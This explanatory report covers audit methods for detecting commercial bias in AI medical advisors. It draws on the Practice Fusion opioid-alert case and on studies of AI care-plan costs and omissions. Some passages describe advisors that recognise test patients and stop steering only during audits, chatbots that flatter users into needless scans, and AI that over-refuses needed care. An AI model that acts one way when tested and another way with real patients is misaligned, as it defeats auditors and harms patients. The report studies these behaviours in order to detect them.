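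The doctors may have prescribed less because they stopped exploiting the patient's ignorance, or because they took the question as a sign that the patient did not want antibiotics. Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, therefore ran further visits. *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, the version published in 2014, explains that they wanted to see what happened without the financial incentive and to separate its effect from that of patients' demand. The researchers concluded that the main cause of the overuse was money, not doctors' beliefs about what patients wanted or needed. They also found that a token gift, such as a pen, could significantly change how a doctor behaved.

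Fangwen Lu's 2014 study varied whether patients had insurance and whether they indicated that they would buy their drugs at the hospital. Doctors wrote significantly more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when the patients planned to buy at the hospital, where the doctors stood to receive a kickback. If the doctors had only thought that insured patients could afford better drugs, those patients' prescriptions should have been more expensive wherever they planned to buy them.

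Lu's method suits AI advisors well, because the auditor can change the financial interest without the owner's help. In one conversation, the woman with back pain could tell a hospital's chatbot that she will have any scan at that hospital. In another, she could say that her insurance covers scans only at a hospital across town. Her need for an MRI is the same in both. The auditor could also switch her between an insurer that pays the hospital well for a scan and one that pays it poorly. Her own share of the cost should stay the same, because good advice might depend on it.

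Auditors can also test software for undertreatment without harming anyone, because they can invent the patient. Gottschalk and colleagues could not ethically study undertreatment by dentists, because a patient with a real problem would have had to go untreated while he visited 180 of them. With a chatbot, an auditor can describe a woman with back pain who has lost control of her bladder, and check whether an insurer's chatbot tells her to wait.

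### Why the difference is enough

The more convincing of these studies use the same logic as the incentive contrast. Suppose an auditor asks an advisor about the woman's back pain 2,000 times. In 1,000 of these trials, another hospital would do the scan, and the advisor recommends an MRI 220 times. In the other 1,000, the hospital that owns the advisor would do the scan, and the advisor recommends an MRI 310 times.

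The difference is nine percentage points. Whatever led to the 220 recommendations, including error and over-caution, should lead to about 220 in the other set too, so it cancels out. The auditor can therefore attribute the extra 90 to the financial interest without consulting a guideline or convening a panel. Critics who disagree about whether the ACR's criteria are too strict or too lax would still have to accept the same difference.

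The level of overtreatment, by contrast, is weak evidence of motive. Gottschalk and colleagues cite a large undercover study in India in which 70% of providers gave an unnecessary treatment, and such overtreatment was common in both public and private practice.

The difference measures steering only if nothing else relevant to the patient changes along with the doctor's financial interest. Whether this condition holds is the main dispute over doctors who own scanners. US law restricts doctors from referring Medicare patients to businesses they have a stake in, but exempts services in their own offices. In *Organizational boundaries of medical practice*, Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues (2012) argue that higher use among doctors who own scanners does not prove that the extra scans are unnecessary, because a scanner in the office is convenient and may serve patients who previously went without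 a scan they needed. An association of orthopaedic surgeons, many of whom own such equipment, helped fund the paper.

The argument is reasonable but has limits. Schneider and colleagues themselves discuss a study of Medicare patients whose doctors referred them for scans at the doctors' own practices. In that study, 74% of the X-rays took place on the day of the visit, but only 15% of the CT and MRI scans did, so most MRI patients still had to make a second trip. They reply that booking the scan on the spot still saves patients effort. With an AI advisor, the auditor can settle the matter by describing two scanners with the same price, waiting time and distance from the patient's home, only one of which belongs to the advisor's owner.

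A difference also does not show which set of answers is right. Some of the extra 90 recommendations might benefit patients, just as some of the extra care in Clemens and Gottlieb's study may have. To measure the harm from the steering, the auditor would still need appropriateness criteria or data on patients' outcomes.

### Asking the same question a thousand times

Gottschalk and colleagues sent more than 6,000 emails to find a suitable patient, interviewed candidates, trained the one they chose and paid 16,671 francs in examination fees, but they got only one answer from each dentist. They therefore could not tell whether 50 dentists would always have recommended a filling to this man or most dentists would have done so on some days.

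An auditor can ask an AI advisor the same question thousands of times in an afternoon. The advice sometimes varies from one run to the next, so the auditor can measure how often the system recommends a scan, then change one sentence about who owns the scanner and measure again. A dentist would remember a patient who came back, but an AI advisor can start each conversation afresh if the auditor turns off any memory of earlier ones.

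An audit needs many different patients as well as repeated questions about each one. From a thousand answers about one woman with back pain, an auditor would get a precise result for her but learn little about how the AI advises a man with chest pain. The right balance between adding patients and repeating questions depends on how much the answers vary.

### Where software differs from doctors

Medicare publishes its fees, so Clemens and Gottlieb could calculate exactly how much each area gained or lost in 1997. The contracts behind an AI advisor are usually private, so an auditor may not know that a chain of imaging centres pays for referrals, and may never think to test scans. Testing many services and suppliers could reveal that the advisor favours one without an obvious reason. But models also pick up preferences from their training data, as the three models that followed American imaging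 guidelines did.

Even when the auditor knows about the financial interest, varying it in the conversation may not change the advice. The doctors in Lu's study could adjust each prescription because they had some idea where the patient would buy the drugs. An AI advisor could do the same if its owner instructed it to favour the owner's scanner. But an owner might instead have trained the model to recommend more scans to everybody, assuming that enough of them would end up at its own hospital. The woman who says she will go across town would then get the same biased advice as everyone else, so the comparison would not reveal the bias.

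An auditor needs an unbiased version of the advisor for comparison to detect that kind of bias. This could be an earlier version, the underlying model before the owner adapted it, or the same model used by an owner who gains nothing from scans. These comparisons are imperfect because owners also adapt models for good medical reasons. For example, a hospital might have made its chatbot more cautious after a patient with a spinal infection received false reassurance.

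The Swiss dentists did not know anyone was recording their decisions, but an AI advisor may get clues that it is being tested. Invented patients often describe their symptoms in the order of a medical textbook, and they may mention details that few real patients volunteer, such as normal bladder function. A company could also notice thousands of nearly identical questions from one account and send them to a version of the advisor that does not steer patients toward more services.

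If the advisor stops steering patients during the test, it stops in both halves of the comparison, and the auditor finds no difference. A test that the advisor recognizes is therefore more likely to clear a biased advisor than to incriminate an honest one. Auditors can make recognition less likely by basing their cases on how real patients write and by spreading the questions over many accounts and several weeks. With patients' permission, they can also compare the test answers with the advice the system gave to real people with similar symptoms. If the system recommended scans much more often to real patients than to invented ones, the auditor should not accept the test result until somebody has explained why.

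## Practice Fusion, clinical software paid to raise prescribing

In January 2020, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made medical records software, admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer to build prompts that would lead doctors to prescribe more of the manufacturer's drugs. Contracts that show who pays for a recommendation rarely become public, but a criminal case exposed Practice Fusion's. The prompts followed fixed rules and did not use a language model, but much like an AI advisor, they used a patient's record to suggest what the doctor might do next.

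Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free and earned money from advertising and sponsored alerts. The company says roughly 30,000 practices came to use it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

### The deal

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true. The manufacturer it calls "Pharma Co. X" was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. According to the Department of Justice, Purdue's chairman later admitted in court that one purpose of the prompt was to increase the company's opioid sales.

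Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in autumn 2013. They first discussed software to help doctors screen patients for risk of opioid abuse, but did not pursue it. By March 2015 a Practice Fusion salesperson was telling colleagues that doctors had become hesitant about high doses and that the average dose of Purdue's leading drug was falling. Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at two groups of patients, those who had never taken opioids and those on short-acting opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release drugs and less profitable for Purdue. Purdue's leading drug was labeled only for severe, constant pain that other treatments could not control.

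Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the alert's cost. One employee wrote, "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal." The sales team would explain it in person.

Under a contract that took effect on 1 March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay Practice Fusion $815,100 for the alert and $144,600 for a study of past data, or $959,700 in total. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. Two weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline that preferred non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and advised doctors who prescribed opioids to start with short-acting ones. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert but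 left out its recommendations.

### How the alert worked

The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had three parts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a questionnaire about the pain if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had a chronic pain diagnosis. The third, which told the doctor to write a follow-up plan, appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

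The doctor filled in the plan from a menu that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. One item was opioid therapy, with "short-acting, long-acting/extended release" in brackets. The menu gave every option equal prominence, regardless of whether the patient's pain was severe or other treatments had been tried. The woman with ten days of back pain would have triggered the third alert by rating her pain at four on two visits.

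By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. In a December presentation, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting from short-acting to extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain, the lowest share among five groups of drugs. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued until spring 2019. By then the alert had fired about 230 million times.

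### What the company admitted

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, made up of just over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges while the company met conditions such as having an independent body approve any future sponsored alert.

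The company admitted that it solicited and received kickbacks and designed the alert to increase sales of extended-release opioids. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, but the claims about those remain allegations.

The evidence that the alerts increased prescribing is weaker than the evidence of motive. Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In the criminal charges, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) inferred from this difference that the alerts had caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions, but the agreed statement does not include that figure. However, the alerts fired for patients in pain, and doctors who see many such patients would probably prescribe more opioids even without the alerts.

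### How it came to light

No public account says that a prescribing statistic exposed the alert. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, traces the case to a woman who died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013. Her doctor had ordered a brain scan that was never done. Her husband sued, and the federal prosecutor who had to defend the clinic came to suspect its records software, made by eClinicalWorks. The prosecutor's office reached a $155 million settlement with eClinicalWorks in 2017 and looked for similar problems at other software companies.

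Miliard reports in *Allscripts subsidiary Practice Fusion served with grand jury subpoena* that the same office first asked Practice Fusion for documents in March 2017, as part of a civil investigation. In *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, Prictor (2022) links the discovery of the kickbacks to separate misconduct, in which the company had concealed defects in its software to get government certification. She adds that exactly how the kickbacks came to light is unclear, and that whistleblowers had started at least two of four comparable cases.

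The alert ran for about two more years after that first request. Proof of motive came from the company's emails and spreadsheets, and investigators cannot count on getting such records intact. In 2024 a court sentenced a former Practice Fusion employee who had pleaded guilty to attempting to obstruct the grand jury's investigation, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024).

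### The effect on prescriptions

In *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, the economists Li and Zhou (2025) measured the alert's effect on Medicare prescriptions. They used federal records to identify 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed, and compared them with about 52,000 doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table gives the average number of claims per doctor per year for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's extended-release drugs.

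| Period | Practice Fusion users | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alert running | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, alert removed | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as regulators and doctors turned against opioids, but it fell less among Practice Fusion users. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and local trends, Li and Zhou estimate that, while the alert was running, users had 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than they otherwise would have had, or about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year. In the three years from 2019, the difference was 11.6%.

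Claims for short-acting opioids, which the alert was not meant to promote, did not rise significantly. The later effect also persisted among doctors who had moved to a new city, so it probably did not come from addicted patients returning for more. Li and Zhou think the doctors had formed a habit. If so, removing a biased advisor would not immediately undo its effect, and an auditor who used the months after its removal as an unbiased baseline would underestimate the bias.

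The study has only three years of data before the alert. The Practice Fusion users also started out prescribing less, so they may have had less to cut. That could explain why the gap narrowed, but not why the users ended up prescribing more than the other doctors. The estimates imply about 13,000 extra Medicare claims among the 5,401 doctors from 2016 to 2018. Since the alert reached 97,000 providers in its first five months, the prosecutors' figure of tens of thousands is plausible.

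### A reasoned exercise: which methods could have caught it?

Apparently no outside auditor tested the alert while it was running, so we can only infer whether the usual methods would have caught it.

A list of low-value services that left out opioids would have missed the increase in prescribing. Schwartz's measures, which mostly count tests and procedures, would have been little help. The Milliman program does count opioids for back pain, but a patient who switched from a short-acting opioid to OxyContin would presumably have counted once with or without the switch. A rule based on the CDC guideline could have worked quite well. The guideline advised considering extended-release opioids only for patients who had taken short-acting ones daily for at least a week, and pharmacy claims could be used to check this because they record the drug, the date and the number of days supplied. But someone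 would have had to write that rule before suspecting a problem. Even with the rule, the national total would have been a poor guide. In Li and Zhou's sample, a 5.9% increase among fewer than a tenth of the doctors raised overall prescribing by only about 0.6%, while the other doctors' prescribing was falling by a fifth.

A chart review might have made the alert look beneficial. The alert prompted doctors to record pain scores, complete a questionnaire and write a plan, so the notes would have appeared to justify treatment more fully. Practice Fusion and Purdue presented similarly favorable results on a poster at a public symposium. Doctors who received the alert completed roughly 4,800 to 6,300 more care plans a month than those who did not, and the share of plans that included opioids fell from 33.1% to 20.2%. But if the total number of plans rose by more than about 64%, the number that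 included opioids rose too. The poster did not report prescriptions. Reviewers who checked each prescription against the drug's label, including whether the patient had already tried other treatments, would have had a better chance of finding unjustified ones, but they could not have learned from the charts that Purdue had paid for the menu.

The alert's effect is visible only when Practice Fusion practices are compared with doctors who used other software. Between the first two periods in the table, claims for long-acting opioids fell by 15% at Practice Fusion practices and by 21% among the other doctors. An analyst who looked only at Practice Fusion practices before and after July 2016 might have credited the alert with reducing opioid use. The long-acting share of all their opioid claims would have given the same impression, because it fell from 4.4% to 3.8%. An outsider could have compared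 the two groups using public data, but only by choosing to examine this drug and this software company, and only after Medicare had published the figures.

The companies could have found out much sooner. According to the charges, a Purdue document from October 2016, three months after the alert went live, proposed comparing doctors who received it with a control group. An outside auditor with the same data could have made the same comparison.

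The quickest check would have been for a pain specialist to spend an afternoon comparing the alert's menu with the CDC guideline. The specialist could have seen that the menu did not steer doctors towards safer treatments first. This would have shown that the advice was poor, but not that the motive was commercial. To establish the motive, an auditor would have needed the earlier drafts, because Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the proposed alert at the request of Purdue's marketing staff.

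### Who pays for medical AI advisors in 2026

OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions, has a business model much like Practice Fusion's: it is free to clinicians and sells advertising. In a *JAMA* study described in Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), Patel and colleagues counted more than 270 million OpenEvidence queries from over 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. About 52% of the queries, or some 140 million, concerned a decision about a particular patient. Practice Fusion's alert fired 230 million times over a similar length of time, but it interrupted doctors who had not asked for advice.

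The study did not assess the quality of the answers or their effect on care. Advertising revenue alone is not evidence of steering, because a company can sell space beside an answer without letting the advertiser influence it. In April 2014, an internal email at Practice Fusion warned that sponsored influence over clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advertisement did not.

Other advisors are funded differently. Atlantic Health, which added K Health's PatientGPT chatbot to its patient portal, can gain when patients book visits with its doctors. Wolters Kluwer sells subscriptions to UpToDate, a clinical reference work with AI features, to hospitals and individual clinicians. Subscriptions give Wolters Kluwer no direct reason to favour a particular drug or scan, but a hospital may prefer to buy a product that does not discourage its most profitable services. An auditor should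 ask who pays for the advisor and which recommended services would earn that payer more, and test those services first.

### Money that favours less care

Some payers gain when patients receive fewer services. In January 2026 Medicare began WISeR, a six-state programme in which technology companies use AI to help review payment requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. The companies do not advise patients, but a similar arrangement could bias an AI advisor toward discouraging care. The services under review include the bone cement procedure for spinal fractures, which is also on Schwartz's list.

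Excessive refusals would look like an improvement on measures of low-value care. Suppose a reviewer blocks 100 services, of which 60 were unjustified and 40 were justified. A measure with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would have flagged 48 of the unjustified services and 4 of the justified ones, so it would record 52 fewer low-value services. It would not record that 40 patients went without care they needed. Detecting this bias requires test patients who clearly need the service, like the woman who has lost control of her bladder.

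## The cost of care plans written by 24 AI systems

An auditor who suspects that an AI advisor recommends too much care needs to know how much AI systems recommend when nobody profits. Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues measured this in a study published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026. They had 24 AI systems write care plans for 200 real patient visits and compared them with the treating doctors' plans. The AI plans cost more than three times as much, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). The researchers ran the systems themselves and nobody carried out the plans, so no hospital or laboratory earned anything from them.

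### How the researchers priced a plan

The 200 de-identified notes are from outpatient and emergency visits in the United States. According to TechTarget, they came from MTSamples, a public collection of notes by practising clinicians. Each AI system wrote a plan from the information the patient had presented with, and the doctor's plan came from the same note. Separate language models picked out the orders in both sets of plans, and the researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. Because the prices came from one list, the cost gap reflects what each plan ordered rather than what a particular hospital charges.

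The extraction step could distort the comparison. A busy doctor might write only "labs today", whereas an AI plan is often a page long and might suggest a thyroid test if the patient is still tired in a month. If the extracting models counted such conditional suggestions as orders, the AI plans would look more expensive than they were. An auditor who copies this method should have clinicians check a sample of extractions from both the doctors' notes and the AI plans.

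Because the notes are public, some of the systems may have seen them in training, including what the doctors decided. That would tend to have the opposite effect, making the systems' plans more like the doctors'.

### Where the excess arose

Plans from the 20 general-purpose AI systems cost an average of $314 a visit, compared with $97 for doctors' plans. The $314 average excludes the four systems built for medicine. The next table combines TechTarget's figures with those Yesil (2026) gives in *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*. Referral costs for both AI and doctors are the total minus the cost of tests, so some rows are off by a dollar because of rounding.

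| Average per visit | Doctors | General-purpose AI systems | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 | $105 |
| Specialist referrals | $26 | $138 | $111 |
| Total | $97 | $314 | $216 |
| New drugs recommended | 0.59 | 1.14 | 0.55 |

Tests and referrals contributed about equally to the excess cost. Measured by cost, the AI systems recommended about two and a half times as much testing as the doctors did and more than five times as much specialist care. If the researchers priced a referral as a single specialist visit, the total leaves out anything the specialist would then order.

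Tests and referrals account for the whole gap, so the total evidently excludes drug prices. An advisor paid by a drug company to favour an expensive brand would therefore not have had a higher total. Schwartz's Medicare rules would miss the half of the gap that came from referrals.

Much of the extra testing came from the 133 of 200 visits (66.5%) in which the doctor had ordered no tests. Stanford Health Policy reports that "every AI system recommended testing" in those visits, which could mean that all 24 did so every time. TechTarget gives a range of 45% to 79%. The two accounts agree if each system added tests to only some of the 133 visits, from about 60 for the lowest system to about 105 for the highest. The range is more informative, and it implies that AI systems agreed with the doctor in many visits that no test was needed.

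The tests the systems added most often were routine blood tests: a blood count, a metabolic panel, a lipid panel, a thyroid test and haemoglobin A1c, which measures long-term blood sugar. Medicare pays less than $20 for each, so all five would cost less than $100. Even a system that ordered all five in 105 of the 200 visits would have raised its average cost by less than $53 a visit, about half of the $105 excess. The rest must have come from more expensive tests or from additions to visits where the doctor had already ordered something. An auditor who counts orders would therefore see mostly blood tests, even though a smaller number of scans may account for most of the added cost.

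### Medical systems and cheaper prompts

The four systems built for medicine had specialised medical training or access to medical literature, but their plans cost no less than those of the general-purpose systems. Yesil puts their plans at 2.7 to 3.5 times the cost of the doctors' plans, or roughly $260 to $340 a visit.

Average costs ranged from $209 a visit for the cheapest AI system to $599 for the most expensive. That $390 difference is nearly twice the average gap between AI systems and doctors.

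Yesil reports that a prompt asking the systems to consider cost reduced the cost of their plans to 2.5 times that of the doctors' plans, and that a prompt asking them to be parsimonious but safe reduced it to 1.4 times. The cost fell from $314 to about $243 with the first prompt and to about $136 with the second. The second prompt removed around four-fifths of the excess over the doctors' cost.

This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone worried about steering. With the same patients and models, a change of instruction more than halved the cost of the recommended care. The company that deploys an advisor writes such instructions, and patients rarely see them. The researchers tested only instructions to spend less, but an instruction to be thorough, or to mention the hospital's own clinics, might raise the cost by as much.

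The study did not measure patients' health, so it cannot show whether the parsimonious prompt cut mostly routine panels or some of the tests that patients needed.

### How good a yardstick is the doctor?

The comparison treats the doctor's documented plan as the normal amount of care, but notes can be incomplete. A doctor may order a test through a separate system or agree on a referral aloud without writing it down. Such omissions would make the doctors' plans look less expensive than they were, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the true costs to be equal, the doctors would have had to leave out $216 of every $314 of care they ordered, or 69%.

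A more serious difficulty is that the doctor examined the patient, while the AI system had only a written summary. Someone who looks well, walks easily and has no tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen may need no tests, but a short note will not convey all of that. An AI system with less information has a legitimate reason to recommend tests to get more. Missing information may therefore explain some of the excess. A chatbot on a patient portal usually has no examination findings either, so it would recommend the extra tests for the same reason, and patients would still pay for them.

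One way to separate these effects is to have doctors who saw the same patients assess the care plans. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes such an experiment at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading feedback from a language model. Clinic doctors who had evaluated and treated the same patients then assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients after reading the feedback. An audit with this design could show whether an added test found anything, which comparing two written plans cannot.

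According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the doctor had omitted. If those plans had an average excess and all of it was justified, about $43 of the $216 would be good care that the doctors had missed, and about $173 would still need an explanation. The true split could be quite different, because a plan may add one important test and four pointless ones.

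The other four-fifths of the plans may not have been wasteful either, because many of the extra orders probably fall into the "uncertain" category of the appropriateness criteria.

Aran describes the systems' output as "suggestions, not plans of care", and expects the clinician to decide which of them the patient needs. If doctors ignore most of the suggestions, spending will rise by much less than $216 a visit. The researchers warn that it could rise by the full amount if nobody reviews the suggestions before they are ordered. A patient who asks a chatbot at home is closer to that situation, although a doctor usually still has to agree to the test.

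### Too many tests and too few

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the NOHARM benchmark, the main danger in AI medical advice was what it left out. This complicates the conclusion a reader might draw from the cost study, that AI systems should simply recommend less.

The benchmark uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice and the specialist answered from the patient's record, without an appointment. Doctors also wrote 1,000 variants of these cases. The researchers compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three doctors from a panel of 29 rated each action on a scale adapted from the RAND/UCLA method. They judged how much harm could result if the advisor recommended an inappropriate action (an error of commission) or failed to recommend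 an appropriate one (an error of omission).

Across 20 prominent language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An advisor that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems.

These findings are compatible with the cost study because the two teams measured different things. The NOHARM panel rated medical harm to the patient and ignored expense. A needless cholesterol test wastes money but rarely causes severe harm, whereas failing to send someone to hospital might. Wu and colleagues say that the panel rated many wasteful actions as uncertain, which does not count as harmful. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems recommend too much care overall.

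One plan can both include unnecessary services and omit necessary ones. Suppose the woman with back pain has lost control of her bladder, and an advisor recommends a blood count, a metabolic panel, a thyroid test and a routine appointment with a spine specialist. This plan might well cost more than the average doctor's, but it leaves out the emergency MRI she needs. An auditor looking only at the total cost would call the advisor over-cautious, when it was not cautious enough about her most urgent symptom.

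Wu and colleagues also measured something close to the cost study's excess. Their measure, restraint, is the share of a model's non-harmful recommendations that the panel rated clearly appropriate rather than equivocal. The most restrained model in an earlier round of tests, OpenAI's o3 mini, scored about 70%, so roughly three in ten of its non-harmful recommendations were equivocal. The models in that round are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But where equivocal recommendations are this common, a steered advisor could add more without being noticed.

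Advice was safest at a moderate level of restraint and less safe with either more or less. The researchers tested this by changing the prompt. In one version, they told the models to limit themselves to five options unless more were necessary and to avoid harm at all costs. In another, they told them to maximise benefit and minimise harm. When the prompt made the models less restrained, advice became less safe from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had started out relatively unrestrained, but safer from OpenAI's GPT-5, which had started out relatively restrained.

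The parsimonious prompt in the cost study could therefore have improved some systems and made others worse. Before an auditor praises a company for reducing the cost of its advisor's plans, someone should test whether the cheaper version still recommends care for patients who clearly need it.

NOHARM also offers a fairer comparison with doctors, because the doctors and AI systems worked from the same written cases. In a randomised study, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI tools, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better with AI available, but they still often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made, and they scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. In these cases, the doctors' plans were shorter than the AI plans partly because the doctors had wrongly left out useful care.

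That result may not fully apply to the 200 visits in the cost study. Primary care doctors had referred the NOHARM cases because something about them was puzzling, and Wu and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to straightforward visits. A patient whose doctor needed no help is more likely to have needed no test.

The clinical AI tools had the lowest rates of severe error in NOHARM, while the medical systems in the cost study wrote care plans that were as expensive as those of the other systems. The two studies may not have tested the same products. Both results could plausibly hold for the same tool, though, because one that looks up the medical literature before answering may be less likely to miss a critical step and may also find published reasons to order additional tests.

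### Why an unpaid advisor recommends so much

Aran and colleagues compare the excess to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The comparison describes the pattern well but does not establish its cause. A language model cannot be sued, though it may have acquired the same tendency from its training data or its developers.

Asking for a care plan is another likely cause, because a long and complete plan looks better than two lines advising rest. In NOHARM, prompts that encouraged completeness improved the scores of general-purpose models, because a more complete list contains fewer omissions. A developer who tuned a model to do well on such a test, with no penalty for expense, would have an incentive to make its plans longer.

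Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, describes how AI could write expensive care plans without making any errors. *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports his warning that a machine designed to optimise care for every individual would put the health system on a path to bankruptcy. A test with a tiny expected benefit and an even smaller risk is worth having for a patient who ignores the price. RAND/UCLA panels follow the same logic because they leave out cost. Wachter also expects a public outcry about "AI death panels" if developers make cost-effectiveness the default. He suggests that the tools offer clinicians several options and explain the trade-offs.

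Pressure from patients could add to the excess. The cost study used written notes, with no patients asking for scans, so any extra care an advisor might recommend to satisfy an insistent patient would add to the $216. This cause is harder to separate from commercial motives than the others are. Wachter says that the chatbots patients use are built "to be sticky", meaning that they keep people coming back. If a company trains its chatbot to please users because satisfied users are worth more to it, and the chatbot then agrees to a needless MRI, a commercial interest has shifted the advice. But the company earns nothing from the MRI, so a test that changes only who owns the scanner would show no difference in the advice.

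AI systems do not always recommend excessive care. The medical reference service epocrates describes an AI system that reached the correct diagnosis more often than doctors did, with testing costs roughly 19% lower. In a Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan, Blizovsky (2026) reports on an Israeli study in which six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases. How much care an AI system recommends depends heavily on its design, its instructions and the cases it receives.

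### Over-caution as the starting point

All 24 systems in the cost study wrote care plans that cost more than doctors' plans, and none had a known sponsor for the extra care. So if an auditor finds that a hospital's advisor recommends three times as much care as the hospital's doctors, the finding matters to patients and insurers, but it is almost no evidence that the advisor was steered.

Comparing the advisor with other AI systems does not solve the problem, because their plans differ so much in cost. A company could alter the cheapest system in the study, at $209 a visit, so that its plans cost 40% more, and the new cost of $293 would still be below the average. A company that deployed the most expensive system unaltered, at $599 a visit, would look the most biased.

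A better baseline is the same model without the company's changes. Suppose a hospital's advisor writes plans that cost $340 a visit, and the hospital's doctors write plans that cost $97. The underlying model, given the same patients and a neutral instruction, writes plans that cost $325. Only the $15 difference between the advisor and the underlying model needs to be explained by something the hospital did. The auditor could then check whether that $15 went to services the hospital sells, and use an incentive contrast to check whether the difference disappears when another hospital would provide those services.

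Even that comparison needs care, because AI systems also react to details that should not matter. When doctors reworded the NOHARM cases without changing the right answer, every model's performance declined. Adding a sentence about who owns the scanner also changes the wording, so it could alter the advice for reasons unrelated to money. An auditor should therefore also test sentences irrelevant to both medicine and money, such as where the patient parked, and record how much the advice changes. A nine-point difference in MRI recommendation rates between scanner owners is strong evidence of bias if the irrelevant sentences shift the rate by one percentage point, but not if they shift it by seven.

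A company can also profit from a chatbot's ordinary over-caution without steering its recommendations. The general-purpose systems recommended an extra $111 of specialist care per visit. If a hospital group's chatbot did the same, and one patient in ten followed the advice and saw the group's own specialists, every 100,000 conversations would bring in about $1.1 million at Medicare rates.

Since October 2026, such a group has known, or could easily have known, that a short instruction removes most of the excess, so leaving it out is a decision. There may be a good medical reason for that decision, since the NOHARM results suggest that an advisor that recommends less care can miss more of what patients need. If safety was the reason, the company should be able to produce tests, with and without the instruction, that measured missed diagnoses as well as cost.

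## Six AI models tested on paired Choosing Wisely scenarios

In an Israeli study, six commercial AI models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases, which seems to contradict the finding that AI systems recommend too much care. Researchers at Clalit, a health fund, and Ben-Gurion University of the Negev gave the models descriptions of patients and recorded whether they recommended particular tests and treatments. Dean Ariel, a family doctor at Clalit, and Guy Laban, of the university's engineering faculty, led the study, which appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026.

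### How the pairs work

According to Blizovsky, the team wrote 225 scenarios based on 15 Choosing Wisely recommendations. In some scenarios, the patient needs no test or treatment. The researchers paired these with nearly identical versions that add details justifying one.

The woman with ten days of back pain could appear in a pair of scenarios. The second version adds only that she had breast cancer three years ago and that her doctor suspects it has spread to her spine, which makes an MRI appropriate. A good advisor should advise against the scan in the first version and recommend it in the second. Her age, her symptoms and the way she describes them are the same in both, so they cannot explain a difference between the answers.

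*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models withheld unnecessary care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%. They did much worse on two tests. They recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients. For patients with a small thyroid nodule found by chance, they recommended an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of cases.

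Electrocardiograms and thyroid ultrasounds may account for most of the unnecessary recommendations. If each of the 15 topics contributed the same number of answers about patients who needed nothing, an overall rate of 5.4% means that the 15 topics' rates add up to 81 percentage points. These two tests contribute 71 of those points, so the other 13 topics would average less than 1%.

Ariel's explanation is that the models learned from medical literature, including doctors' "less disciplined habits", and make mistakes mainly where doctors themselves hesitate. But if experts disagree about a test, the answer key is also open to dispute. Some of the 42.8% may be defensible advice that an expert panel would rate uncertain.

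Laban warned that on identical cases, the rate of unnecessary recommendations ranged from below 10% to 80% across the six models. A high rate alone, like a high care plan cost, would therefore not show that a hospital had altered its advisor.

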